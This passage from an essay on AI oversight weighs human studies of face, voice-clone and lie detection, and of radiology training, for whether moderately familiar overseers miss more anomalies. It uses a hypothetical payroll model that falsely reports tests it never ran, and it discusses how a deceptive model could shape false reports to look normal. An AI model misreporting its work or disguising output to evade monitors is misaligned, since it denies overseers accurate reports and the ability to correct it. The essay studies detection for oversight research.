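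The extra misses in this example come from a misplaced cut-off, as they do when trust makes Ben demand too much evidence, although nobody here has come to expect fewer impostors. An overseer who has read only normal outputs is in much the same position as the network after averaging. The remedy would be to see anomalies beside normal outputs that resemble them. Some evidence from people supports this. Noyes and colleagues describe an experiment by Dwyer and Vladeanu in which people picked a face out of a line-up most accurately if they had learned it among very similar faces.

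### Do people show the dip?

Testing whether human viewers go through such a stage requires experiments with at least three levels of familiarity. Clutterbuck and Johnston (2002), in *Exploring Levels of Face Familiarity by Using an Indirect Face-Matching Measure*, asked people to match whole faces with pictures of only the internal features (eyes, nose and mouth). People were fastest with highly familiar faces, slower with moderately familiar ones and slowest with unfamiliar ones. With external features, such as hair, familiarity only helped people decide that two pictures showed different individuals, which they did faster when the face was highly familiar than when it was unfamiliar.

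These results show no dip, but they concern speed, and a fast decision can be wrong. The familiarity levels were also approximate, because eight raters from outside the experiment decided which celebrities counted as moderately familiar, according to *Face Recognition in Challenging Situations* (Noyes, 2016). The middle level in *Demonstrating how unfamiliar faces become familiar using a face matching task* (Clutterbuck and Johnston, 2005) consisted of faces that people had just learned, and Noyes reports that matching speed again rose with familiarity.

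Noyes's own experiment, which used 30 celebrities and their professional lookalikes, is the closest test of the hypothesis with faces. For each celebrity, 30 students saw two pairs of photographs. One pair showed the celebrity twice, and the other showed the celebrity and the lookalike. The students decided whether each pair showed one person or two. Afterwards they placed a picture of each celebrity along a one-metre scale to show how well they had known the face before the test. Noyes divided the scale into five bands.

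| Familiarity (0–100) | Share of faces | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 35% | 72% |
| 20–39 | 9% | 70% |
| 40–59 | 10% | 77% |
| 60–79 | 8% | 81% |
| 80–100 | 39% | 90% |

Guessing would give 50%. The only possible dip, from 72% to 70%, is well within the margin of error. Both figures combine genuine pairs and lookalikes, so the drop doesn't show that misses increased. When Noyes analysed the two kinds separately, accuracy rose with familiarity for both, with no sign that it rose differently for lookalikes. If tolerance had grown faster than the ability to reject lookalikes, people with a little familiarity should have done better on the genuine pairs and worse on the lookalikes.

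A dip of a few percentage points would still have been hard to detect, because only about 80 of the 900 lookalike pairs the students judged involved celebrities in the 20–39 band. With 70% correct, the standard error from 80 decisions is about five points. But a dip as large as the invented 31-point gap between Ana and Ben, who miss 64% and 95% of anomalies, should have been obvious.

When Noyes repeated the test with images reduced to 30 by 45 pixels, accuracy still rose gradually with familiarity. At 20 by 30 pixels the steady rise began to break down, but people kept an advantage with extremely familiar faces. So when the evidence is faint, moderate familiarity may add very little, rather than reduce accuracy, and the benefit may come only with thorough familiarity.

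This evidence tests only part of the hypothesis. Half of Noyes's pairs contained an impostor, and the students knew that lookalikes would appear. They didn't see a run of genuine photographs that might have made them less careful, so the experiment provides little evidence about growing trust or reduced checking. It is mainly evidence against the idea that a little familiarity makes people worse at telling a genuine example from an impostor.

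### Deliberate disguise

Lookalikes resemble their targets naturally, whereas a deceptive model might shape its output to pass as normal. In *Deliberate disguise in face identification*, Noyes and Jenkins (2019) asked 26 volunteers to disguise themselves in two ways. In evasion, the volunteers tried not to look like a photograph of themselves. In impersonation, they tried to look like a photograph of someone else, who was either similar to them or chosen at random. They could use any method except those a passport check would not allow, such as hats and masks, and the most successful disguises won £50.

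Thirty strangers then judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Evasion cut their accuracy by 35 percentage points and impersonation by 9. Another 30 strangers did the same task after the researchers had explained the disguises and told them that half the pairs involved one, but they were not reliably more accurate.

Friends and colleagues of the volunteers did much better. They were right about 98% of the time when the disguise was an impersonation and 87% when it was an evasion. The averages that Noyes and Jenkins report imply that the informed strangers scored roughly 84% against impersonators who already resembled their targets, and 67% against evasion. In oversight terms, people who knew the faces had far fewer misses and fewer false alarms. They were also slightly older than the strangers and had studied psychology for longer, but Noyes and Jenkins give good reasons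 to doubt that this explains their higher accuracy, including that most training fails to improve face matching.

The study has only two levels of familiarity, but it does support the other half of the hypothesis, that thorough familiarity protects against impostors.

Noyes and Jenkins suggest that impersonation is harder than evasion because there are many ways to stop looking like oneself, but only a few ways to look like a particular other person. Any new hair colour helps with evasion, for example, but it helps with impersonation only if it matches the target's. The volunteers could also do little to change their eyes, noses and mouths, the features that people who know a face rely on.

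### A face has one owner

In all these experiments, the impostor is a different person, but an AI model can produce a bad output without any impostor. When the payroll model reports tests that it never ran, an overseer who recognises its style perfectly will correctly conclude that the message came from the usual model. Familiarity helps most with identifying the source of an output, but identifying the source does not reveal this kind of fault. The comparison with faces is much closer when someone has replaced the model or an update has changed it, because the output then comes from a different source.

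Another difference is that a person has to work to look like someone else and usually leaves traces, while a model's false report may be written in the same style as its true ones. So familiar viewers' 98% success against impersonators is a poor guide to how often Chloe would catch a false claim in an otherwise normal message.

Overseers also learn from examples that are harder to verify than those people use to learn a friend's face. Every genuine photograph of a friend correctly shows how the friend can look, and a name, a voice or the setting usually confirms who it is. A model's reports may be wrong without anyone knowing, so false reports can become part of what the overseer considers normal.

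## Does knowing a voice help people detect a fake of it?

A voice-cloning program learns from recordings of a real speaker and copies the speaker's pitch, accent and rhythm. A cloned voice is therefore a closer parallel to a false report in a model's usual style than a lookalike is.

Even real voices are hard to recognise. *Flexible voices* (Lavan, Burton and colleagues, 2018) describes how much one person's voice can vary. People raise their pitch for babies and pets, sound different when they have a cold, and can imitate others. In one experiment, people who had never seen a television series sorted 30 short clips of two of its characters by speaker, and thought they heard between four and nine people.

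### Sorting real voices

In *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity*, Stevenage, Symons and colleagues (2019) gave 45 people a harder version of this task. The listeners sorted 52 clips of three women reading the children's story *Mr Tickle*, without knowing how many speakers there were. The women taught psychology at a university, and 22 of the listeners were their students or colleagues. The students had attended the speakers' lectures twice a week for at least five weeks. The researchers excluded two of the 22 from the analysis because they knew only one of the speakers.

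| Measure | Knew the speakers | Did not know them |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of groups (correct answer: 3) | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| Average number of clips grouped with the wrong speaker | 1.0 | 10.1 |
| Chance of grouping two clips of one speaker | 93% | 47% |
| Chance of grouping clips of two different speakers | 1% | 9% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Familiarity with a voice helped listeners group each speaker's clips together and tell different speakers apart. Putting one woman's clip in another woman's group is the error that corresponds to missing a fake.

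Earlier studies with voices from the television series *Orange Is the New Black* and *Breaking Bad* had found that familiarity mainly helped people recognize when clips came from the same speaker. Fans sorted the clips into fewer groups than people who had not seen the series, but neither group often mixed up the characters. The most likely reason for the difference is how similar the speakers sounded. In the *Mr Tickle* task, people who did not know the voices grouped clips of the two most similar women together 17% of the time, but only 5% when one of the clips came from the third woman, whose voice was more distinctive. If an impostor sounds nothing like the real speaker, even someone who doesn't know the real voice will reject the impostor, so familiarity helps little. Familiarity should therefore reduce misses mainly when an anomaly closely resembles normal output.

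Five weeks of lectures is closer to Ben's two weeks with the payroll model than to Chloe's year. Listeners who knew the speakers wrongly accepted impostors about a tenth as often as strangers did, whereas they should have done so more often if moderate familiarity made people readier to accept impostors. The comparison is imperfect because the listeners who knew the speakers included colleagues as well as students, and the colleagues may have known the voices much better. Before the task, everyone also rated how well they knew 18 members of staff, including the three speakers. The researchers meant this as a reminder, and it may have helped the students and colleagues guess who was speaking and how many voices to expect.

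Familiarity may also cover only the kinds of sound a listener has heard from the speaker. Stevenage and colleagues describe an experiment in which listeners judged whether two clips, each of vowels or laughter, came from the same person. Listeners who knew the speakers did better overall, but switching from vowels to laughter hurt their performance as much as it did for listeners who didn't. Those who knew the speakers were their students, and may seldom have heard them laugh. Similarly, Ben has read sixty messages about successful repairs and may not know how the model writes when a repair fails.

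### A partner, a new voice and a stranger

Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan compared three levels of familiarity in *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*. They recruited 16 couples, who on average had been together for more than five years and talked for about 35 hours a week. Each participant heard their partner's voice, a voice they had learned in five to ten minutes of training, and a voice they had heard only once. Participants recognised the voice they had trained on about 81% of the time.

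In the first test, the participants heard sounds such as "um" and "mm" that lasted little more than half a second and chose which of the three people had made each one. They were right 91% of the time for their partner, 64% for the newly learned voice and 47% for the stranger. Guessing would give 33%. A control group who didn't know the partners learned the partners' voices in the laboratory and scored only 63% on them, so those voices were not simply easier to recognise.

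Participants recognized voices better the more familiar they were, but their mistakes did not follow the same steady pattern. In a second test, which used whole sentences, they never mistook the stranger for their partner, but they mistook the stranger for the newly learned speaker 55% of the time. They named the newly learned speaker correctly only 71% of the time. If rejecting the stranger counts as a hit and rejecting the newly learned speaker as a false alarm, these figures give a sensitivity (d′) of only 0.45. The training had taught them to put a name to the new voice, but not to tell it reliably from a stranger's.

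This supports one half of the middle-dip hypothesis, that people moderately familiar with a voice accept more impostors than people who know it thoroughly. It cannot test the other half, because nobody can mistake a stranger for someone whose voice they have never heard. The participants also had to choose one of three names, so anyone who could not tell the new voice from the stranger's had to guess.

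Kanber and colleagues then altered the voices in two steps, shifting the pitch and the apparent length of the speaker's vocal tract. They had no firm prediction about whether knowing a partner's voice well would make people accept larger changes, which is the worry about growing tolerance, or make them stricter.

| Voice | Recognised unaltered | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
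| Partner | 99% | 87% | 62% |
| Newly learned | 71% | 56% | 48% |

The two-step alteration reduced recognition of the partner by 37 percentage points, compared with 23 for the newly learned voice, though recognition of the partner also had further to fall. In the study, rejecting an altered clip of the partner was an error because the voice was still the partner's, but an overseer's job would be to notice the alteration. If the two-step clips are treated as anomalies, d′ is about 2.0 for the partner and 0.6 for the newly learned voice. Yet participants accepted more of the altered clips from their partner (62%) than from the newly learned speaker (48%). Counting only misses would make them seem worse at noticing changes to the voice they knew best, but only because they also rejected 29% of the newly learned speaker's unaltered clips.

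### Clones of famous people

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes tests in which people judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, but were right about whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Because a good clone sounds like the person it imitates, knowing that person's voice may not help listeners detect the fake.

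Knowing a voice may even make people worse at detecting a fake of it, according to preliminary findings from Hope McVean of Lancaster University in an article for CREST, a British research centre on security threats. The 120 listeners in McVean's study identified about 73% of the fakes of Linus Sebastian, who has a limited fanbase, but only 63% of the fakes of Donald Trump.

One explanation is that people who know a speaker also have opinions about them. Many listeners' comments showed strong dislike of Trump, and one listener decided that a clip must be genuine because the speaker was an "idiot". An overseer who thinks a model is careless could make the same mistake by accepting a careless report as typical of it.

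However, with only one speaker at each level, the ten-point gap could mean that the Trump clones were better. McVean's article also gives no accuracy for genuine clips, so listeners may have been more willing to call any Trump clip real without being worse at telling real from fake. Accuracy on fakes alone can miss changes in that ability. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants identified 71.2% of fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 study, but their accuracy on genuine recordings was 64.1%, down from 72.7%. As a result, d′, which measures how well listeners distinguish real from fake, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9.

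In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) played 28 Spanish speakers real and cloned clips of Spanish celebrities and asked after each clip whether they knew the voice. Listeners told real clips from cloned ones with 76.7% accuracy when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not, which was not a significant difference.

This is weak evidence that familiarity makes no difference. The 28 listeners each judged twenty such clips, giving at most 560 judgments. Even if half involved known voices, the 2.8-point gap would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the data would be consistent with familiarity raising accuracy by ten points or lowering it by four. Both accuracy figures also combine real and cloned clips, so they do not show how many fakes listeners missed. Listeners said whether they knew the voice after hearing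 the clip, so they might have marked a celebrity they knew as unknown because the clone was poor. Poor clones are easy to detect, so this would have raised the accuracy for "unknown" voices.

Knowing the language seemed to matter more than knowing the speaker. The same listeners, almost none of whom knew Japanese, were right about 74.5% of the Spanish interviews but only 57.7% of the Japanese ones. The gap might also reflect differences in clone quality, as López-Jareño and colleagues acknowledge. But *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* found little association between detection and a listener's native language.

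### The survey behind the 80% figure

López-Jareño and colleagues contrast their result with a survey of 200 people in *Hello, It's Me* (Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, 2021), in which listeners detected about 50% of fakes of unfamiliar voices and 80% of fakes of familiar ones. The survey had three levels of familiarity, though, and the 80% applies only to Donald Trump and Michelle Obama. The middle level was four speakers whom listeners had heard beforehand in a single clip of 30 seconds to two minutes. Listeners detected 50.3% of the fakes of these speakers and 50.0% of the fakes of strangers, so the short introduction gave them no advantage.

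Listeners heard two clips and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the same person had spoken both. The table below counts "not sure" as flagging the pair, because an overseer who is unsure can still investigate. A miss is a "yes" to a real clip paired with a fake, and a false alarm is a "no" or "not sure" to two real clips of one speaker.

| Speaker | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) |
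|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 17.3% | 9.1% | 2.28 |
| Briefly familiar | 18.5% | 30.4% | 1.41 |
| Famous | 4.1% | 23.6% | 2.46 |

Sensitivity is lowest for briefly familiar speakers, but hardly in the way the hypothesis predicts. Listeners miss only about one percentage point more of the fakes than they do with strangers. Nearly all of the loss in sensitivity comes from listeners doubting genuine recordings. If a little familiarity had made them more trusting or more tolerant of variation, they should have doubted fewer of these recordings.

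Each familiarity level used different speakers, so the dip in sensitivity may not come from familiarity. Two genuine clips of a stranger may have sounded more alike than two genuine clips of a briefly familiar speaker. There were only four speakers at the middle level and two at the top, so a few unusual recordings could also have shifted the results. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of the recordings, researchers would have to play the same clips to people who knew the speakers to different degrees, as Stevenage and colleagues did with real voices.

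Wenger and colleagues also compare their results with a similar survey from six years earlier. Listeners in that survey identified 48% of fakes when they did not know the speaker or had just been introduced to the voice, and 50% when the speaker was famous. That 2-point gap had grown to 30 points by 2021. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people had become more aware of fake speech. If so, knowing a voice may help mainly when the listener already suspects a fake.

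The quality of the clones may explain why familiarity helped listeners so much more in Wenger and colleagues' 2021 study than in López-Jareño and colleagues' study. Wenger and colleagues used freely available software and 30 seconds of the speaker's voice. López-Jareño and colleagues used a commercial service, made at least three versions of each clone and kept the best. Better clones have fewer differences from the real voice for a familiar listener to notice.

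Fame is also a poor measure of familiarity because it shows how many people know a voice, not how much of it any one listener has heard. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) points out that political speakers are a special case because most listeners know them well and their speeches have characteristic rhythms and content. The University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) describes plans to test whether the public can tell the actor's voice from a licensed replica. McVean intends to move on from celebrities to friends and family.

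### Clones of friends, colleagues and relatives

People seem to hear something wrong in a clone of a friend's voice. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated recordings and clones of themselves and their friend for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. People who knew the speaker rated the clones as less trustworthy and competent than the recordings, or about the same, while strangers tended to prefer the clones.

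Rosi and colleagues suggest that voice-cloning software smooths accents and speaking styles into something closer to what listeners generally like. A newcomer to an AI model might similarly trust a bland, fluent message more than an uneven one, which is another reason to doubt that newcomers are as wary as Ana. But the experiment measured impressions, and a friend who likes a clone less may not realise it is a clone.

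In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which listeners recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. This is lower than in most of the 12 listening studies they review, many of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%. Familiarity may have made the listeners too trusting, or the clone may have been very good. Comparing them with people who had never heard the professor would help to decide between these explanations, but Gohsen and colleagues mention no such group.

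In all these experiments except one version of the 2021 survey, the listeners probably knew or guessed that some voices might be fake. Wenger and colleagues also tested people who had no reason to suspect a fake. They invited 14 graduate students in computer science to a video call, supposedly about speech recognition. Two researchers from the students' department asked the questions with their cameras off, and one of them spoke only through clips of a cloned voice. That researcher used the clips to ask each student to visit a website and give their student ID number, and all 14 did both without hesitation.

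Seven of the students did not know that researcher's voice at all, five knew it slightly or moderately, and two knew it very or extremely well. Everyone complied, so the results could not have shown a dip in detection at moderate familiarity. Four students said afterwards that the voice had seemed off. All four were among the few whom the researchers had not told beforehand that their colleague was ill. Another student found the voice weird but said, "since I trust you both, I just went [with] it". Others thought it would have been rude to comment. An overseer can likewise notice that a message is odd and approve it anyway, and a test that counts only final decisions would record this as a failure to notice.

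Knowing a relative's or friend's voice well may not protect people from a clone of it. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes scam calls that researchers staged with seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a clone of the familiar voice and a trusted phone number. The combination was highly persuasive. The study included no calls in unfamiliar voices for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the number. The only immediate defence participants saw was to agree on a secret codeword, which works regardless of how good the clone is or how well the listener knows the voice.

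## Does knowing how someone behaves when honest help in catching their lies?

The payroll model's false report is more like a lie than a cloned voice. In experiments on lying, researchers can also control how many honest statements an observer sees from a person before judging that person, which researchers could not do in most of the studies of faces and voices.

People are poor at detecting strangers' lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 short messages, half of them lies. Judges were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but about 48% of lies. Their sensitivity (d′) was 0.24, compared with 1.0 for even the newcomer, Ana, in the payroll example.

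This tendency to believe others is known as truth bias. Bond and DePaulo attribute it partly to most people's reluctance to call someone a liar. People excuse their own lies as practical necessities, but calling someone else's statement a lie implies that the person is a liar.

### Counted samples of honesty

In *Baseline Familiarity in Lie Detection* (1995), observers watched zero, one, two or four samples of a person telling the truth before judging whether that person was lying. Accuracy rose linearly with the number of samples, and observers who had seen four did better than those who had seen none. This is evidence against a dip in accuracy after one or two samples. Observers who had seen more samples also tended to judge more statements true, but this trend fell just short of statistical significance.

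Rising accuracy can hide a rise in misses. Suppose half of the statements are lies, and write A for the share of judgments that are correct and J for the share of statements that observers call true. Then

miss rate = 50% + J − A

Observers miss more lies whenever the share of statements they believe rises by more percentage points than their accuracy does. Bond and DePaulo's figures suggest this may happen. They compared studies where judges had some earlier exposure to the speaker with studies where they had none, adjusting for differences such as the speaker's motivation and whether judges could see or only hear the speaker. The last column below applies the formula to their averages.

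| Earlier exposure to the speaker | Called true | Correct | Lies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 53.1% | 52% |
| Some | 61.9% | 54.6% | 57% |

The same figures imply that d′ rose from about 0.15 to 0.24. Judges with some exposure were better at telling lies from truths but still missed more lies. Ben differed from Ana in the same way when his trust increased more than his ability to discriminate.

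This evidence is suggestive at best. The averages for belief and accuracy come from partly different sets of studies, and without the adjustment the rise in misses shrinks to little more than one percentage point. Bond and DePaulo also found 21 comparisons that are better evidence because the judges with and without exposure took part in the same experiment. In these, exposure raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.9%. The comparisons measured only accuracy, so misses could have risen or fallen. They would have risen if exposure increased the share of statements called true by more than about 3.7 points.

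An older review, Kalbfleisch's *Accuracy In Deception Detection* (1985), found that observers were most accurate when they had moderate familiarity with the speaker, the reverse of the hypothesis. It pooled four experiments, three of them by Brandt, Miller and Hocking, in which some observers first watched a clip of the speaker telling the truth. Accuracy rose with each viewing up to three. Observers who had watched the clip six times did worse than those who had watched it once, but better than those who had never seen it.

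However, the observers watched the same clip each time, so they could learn little from later viewings about how the speaker's honest behaviour varied. Kalbfleisch suggests that six viewings left people bored or tired. The review also could not estimate sampling error, so the fall could be due to chance.

Four samples, or one sample viewed six times, are far fewer than the sixty messages Ben has read. These experiments cover only the early stages of familiarity, and accuracy could still drop later. Judges were also told to look for lies, and usually half of the statements were false, so there was no long run of honest statements to make them less alert.

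### Closeness, confidence and belief

Friends and couples have seen each other in far more situations than a few recorded samples can cover. In 1986, McCornack and Parks proposed that this familiarity can make them worse at catching each other's lies. They argued that people who are close become confident that they can read each other, so they presume honesty, which makes them less accurate. *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016) reports that a 1992 study of couples by Levine and McCornack supported the later steps. The more confident people were that they could read their partner, the more they believed that partner and the less accurate they were.

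Confidence seems to grow faster than skill. In *Examining the role of speaker familiarity and statement practice on deception detection*, Cash, Spenard and Russell had people judge speakers they already knew, speakers they had become familiar with during the experiment, and strangers. People thought they had done best with the speakers they already knew. They were more accurate with those speakers than with strangers, but no more accurate than with the newly familiar speakers. The experiment had the three levels of familiarity needed to test the middle-dip hypothesis, and accuracy at the middle level was not reliably worse than at the top. But accuracy here again combines two kinds of error, missing lies and doubting true statements.

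There is also evidence that familiarity increases trust, even when people have reason to be careful. Swann, Silvera and Proske (1995), in *On “knowing your partner”*, studied how people judge the riskiness of potential sexual partners. In the first study, participants were confident that they could tell when someone was lying about risky behaviour, but they could not. In the second, participants who became more familiar with a person who was HIV positive lowered their estimates of that person's riskiness, despite an explicit warning from the researchers. If overseers react in the same way, telling Ben that the model sometimes makes false reports may do little to offset the trust created by sixty good ones.

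The weak step in this argument is the claim that believing more messages makes judges less accurate. Across the studies in Bond and DePaulo's review, the share of messages that judges called true had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r = −0.008). When there are as many truths as lies, a more trusting judge correctly identifies more truths but misses about as many additional lies.

When lies are rare, trust even raises accuracy. The communication researcher Levine predicts overall accuracy by averaging accuracy on truths and on lies, weighted by the share of messages that are each. With Bond and DePaulo's averages, judges would be right 54% of the time if half the messages were lies and 61% if one in twenty were.

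So McCornack and Parks could be wrong about accuracy even if closeness does make people miss more lies.

### Are friends worse than both strangers and spouses?

McCornack and Parks's argument includes no reason why people would start missing fewer lies once they know each other thoroughly. Lie detection would be worst at moderate familiarity only if couples avoided the problem that makes friends miss lies.

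Comadena found in *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates* that intimate partners were generally more accurate than friends at judging whether the other person was telling the truth, about both facts and feelings. Wives were more accurate than husbands, so intimacy did not help everyone equally.

Comadena compared friends with partners but not with strangers. Morris and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Anderson that compared partners with strangers. In that study, people said, truthfully or not, that they found another person attractive, and their romantic partners were worse than strangers at telling which statements were lies. If partners do better than friends and strangers do better than partners, friends do worst of all, as the hypothesis predicts.

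But the two results can't be compared directly. Anderson's partners did worst when the speaker was hiding an attraction to someone else, which a partner may prefer not to know about. In a less threatening task, Morris and colleagues found that friends clearly did better than strangers. They filmed people's faces as they watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips, and asked them to fake the opposite reaction to half. Judges could tell real reactions from faked ones 61% of the time for a friend and 48% for a stranger. Friends did better on both real and faked reactions, so they missed fewer fakes.

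*Reading nonverbal cues to emotions* (Sternglanz and DePaulo, 2004) compared strangers, less close friends and closer friends. The judges watched silent videos of 48 people describing a time when they had felt very happy, sad or angry. The speakers hid the emotion half of the time. Friends identified the emotions better than strangers overall, but less close friends were better than closer friends at recognising hidden sadness and anger. The hypothesis requires the opposite, that moderately familiar judges do worse than those who know the speaker best.

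One explanation Sternglanz and DePaulo discuss is motivated inaccuracy, in which people fail to see what they would rather not see. Close friends may avoid probing a hidden feeling out of respect for each other's privacy. Many lies between friends are also kind. Morris and colleagues cite a diary study in which 44% of lies told to friends were meant to protect them from bad feelings or make them feel good.

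An overseer does not need to show a model this kind of tact, so the disadvantage of closeness may not apply to AI. But overseers can have other motives. If Ben's deadline depends on the tests having passed, he has a reason to believe the report, regardless of how many messages he has read.

### Who changes as a friendship grows?

Morris and colleagues tested the same 45 pairs of friends one month and six months into their friendship. At six months, judges assessed new recordings of their friend and reassessed the old ones. If judges had learned to read their friends, they should have done better on the old recordings too.

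| Judges | Old recordings, at one month | Old recordings, at six months | New recordings, at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 56% | 56% | 66% |
| Less close friends | 64% | 64% | 60% |

Close friends improved only on the new recordings. Morris and colleagues conclude that the people on screen had changed how they expressed themselves, and that the judges had not become better at reading them. The ten-point gain in judging whether a reaction was real was not statistically significant, but the gain in guessing the friend's actual emotion, from 57% to 72%, was significant and followed the same pattern.

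This weakens the idea that overseers can solve the problem by becoming thoroughly familiar with a model. A friend may become easier to read over the months, but there is no particular reason to expect the same of the model Chloe oversees. Any gain would have to come from her own learning, and that kind of learning produced no improvement in these friendships.

Chloe has an advantage over most friends because she can open the log and find out whether a report was true. Friends rarely learn which of each other's expressions were fake. Kalbfleisch describes an experiment by Zuckerman, Koestner and Alton that tested this kind of feedback. Judges who learned after each of eight recordings whether the speaker had lied were right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for judges who weren't told. When half of the feedback was false, accuracy was only 53%. A year of reading reports may therefore help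 Chloe far less if nobody checks them against the log.

Familiarity might also make people uneasy about a lie without changing their final verdict. Morris and colleagues review studies in which people felt less confident and more suspicious while watching a liar, even when they then judged the liar honest. In the few studies that included friends or couples, this indirect detection was stronger for them than for strangers. OpenAI's testers, who said the sycophantic update felt slightly off, may have had a similar reaction. Researchers still disagree about whether such impressions are more accurate than direct judgments.

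### When a baseline misleads

Interviewers sometimes make the same comparison deliberately, which is called baselining. They observe how someone talks when telling the truth and then look for departures from it. Choosing the honest sample is difficult. Small talk at the start of an interview is easy to get, but even an honest person may talk differently once the questions turn to a crime. A comparable truth baseline reduces this problem by using a truthful statement on a similar matter, made under similar conditions.

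Caso, Palena and colleagues (2019) showed 74 observers ten interviews in which people lied or told the truth about a set of tasks. Observers who saw interviews with a comparable truth baseline were more accurate than those who saw interviews with a small-talk baseline. This does not show that either baseline is better than none.

Reading the payroll model's true report on a routine repair may not prepare Ben well to judge its report on a difficult one. If the model writes longer, more hesitant messages when a repair is hard, Ben could mistake these effects of difficulty for signs that the report is false. He could also learn to excuse hesitant messages because the first few turned out to be true.

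Even an informative baseline may not help observers detect lies. In *A comparable truth baseline improves truth/lie discrimination* (2022), true statements contained more detail than the same speaker's baseline, while lies contained less. However, a second experiment did not show that having the baseline made observers more accurate.

*Detecting deception using comparable truth baselines* (2022) had a worse outcome. Truth tellers added more details about sounds and timing, relative to their baselines, than liars did, but observers did not notice the pattern. Those who had seen an honest baseline recognised fewer truths and no more lies, which in oversight terms means more false alarms and no fewer misses. Similarly, listeners in the survey by Wenger and colleagues doubted more genuine recordings of briefly familiar voices without catching more fakes.

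These results go against the idea that a little familiarity always makes people more trusting. An honest sample gives an observer something to compare a new statement with, but any two statements differ in many ways, and the sample does not show which differences matter. Some observers may dismiss all the differences as ordinary variation and miss more lies, as the hypothesis predicts. Others may treat harmless differences as suspicious, which would not lead to extra misses.

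Researchers who counted details found differences that observers overlooked. Chloe's advantage over Ben may come more from knowing which feature to count than from having read more messages.

### False reports without nerves

A liar may be afraid of being caught, and people who know the liar well might notice the strain. A model's false report need not contain any equivalent of that strain. But visible strain does not help judges much, so its absence does not mean that overseers are much worse off than people judging a human speaker. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges who saw silent video were right 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. They did better with written transcripts, which were not reliably worse than video with sound.

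Judges may even use the wrong signs. Bond and DePaulo argue that people picture a liar as anxious and ashamed, so they believe calm liars and doubt nervous truth tellers. In Comadena's study, friends and partners tended to judge someone deceptive when that person spent less time gesturing. Gesturing time accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in their ratings, and the length of eye contact and smiles did not reliably predict the ratings. An overseer reading text does not have these cues, but people use them badly even when they do.

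The more serious difference is that a language model can put as much detail in a false report as in a true one, whereas people in the baseline experiments gave less detail when they lied than in their baseline statements. In the original payroll example, Chloe noticed that the model had left out its usual list of commands. If it had invented a list with plausible running times, the message would have matched her idea of normal and could have made her more confident that the tests had passed.

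Someone who knows the facts can catch a false statement even when it sounds normal. Morris and colleagues describe an experiment in which people recorded messages meant to lead their friends to the right song out of four and strangers to a wrong one. Most of them included false personal details, which friends recognised as untrue and strangers did not. The friends did not need to notice any change in manner. Similarly, if Chloe knows that the 212 tests take twenty minutes to run and the model reports success after two, she can reject the report however normal it looks. But Ana could do the same on her first day if she knew the payroll program.

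## Do people partway through training miss more than beginners?

A trainee radiologist learns to read X-rays in general, not the quirks of one patient, so this skill resembles Chloe's growing knowledge of payroll software more than her year with one model. Studies of training are still worth examining because they often compare three or more levels of experience, and a few found what looks like a dip in performance partway through.

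### Radiologists and unusual films

In a classic 1988 study by Lesgold and colleagues, third- and fourth-year residents (doctors in specialist training) did worse on some X-ray films than first- and second-year residents, according to Raufaste's *Modeling Cognitive Flexibility of Super Experts in Radiological Diagnosis* (1999). Experts whom other radiologists considered outstanding did best. Lesgold and colleagues suggested that beginners first learn to recognise normal anatomy by eye and later learn to reason about disease, and that for a while, on certain films, this reasoning conflicts with what they have learned to see.

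The dip appeared only on some films and some of the time. Even the least experienced group had already spent a year or two reading X-rays, so they were not newcomers like Ana.

Raufaste and two colleagues found a similar pattern in 1998 when they separated typical features of a film from atypical ones. Ordinary practising radiologists did better than novices on typical features but worse on atypical ones. Outstanding experts did better than both groups on both kinds of feature. In *Expertise and radiological-diagnosis*, Raufaste (1998) had 22 radiologists with different levels of experience interpret two complex films, so the groups were probably small.

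A well-known error in radiology, called "satisfaction of search", may explain part of the fall. After finding one obvious problem on a film, a doctor is less likely to notice a second, fainter one, such as a small nodule in the lung. Raufaste reports that this effect was stronger in ordinary radiologists than in novices, while outstanding experts avoided it on some films. The proposed explanation is that doctors associate an obvious feature with a diagnosis, and then attend to whatever bears on that diagnosis. In novices, this association is still weak, so it has less influence on where they look.

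An eye-tracking study that Raufaste cites found that doctors had looked at most of the nodules they missed and had wrongly classed them as normal variation. Ben makes the same mistake if he sees the list of commands is missing and decides the model sometimes leaves it out. He would be more likely to make it if the message also contained something obvious to investigate, such as an odd tax code.

In the study by Lesgold and colleagues, the low point came late in training. In the 1998 study it came among fully qualified radiologists, so experience alone had evidently not brought them past it. Raufaste attributes the advantage of outstanding experts to their daily work, which includes research, teaching and the cases that other radiologists find too difficult. They often have to explain their reasoning and are used to finding that the first answer is wrong. They may also have been unusually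 good from the start, in which case other radiologists would not go on to improve in the same way. If these results carry over to oversight, a year of approving routine messages might leave Chloe at the low point, like an ordinary radiologist in the 1998 study.

### When a familiar answer comes to mind first

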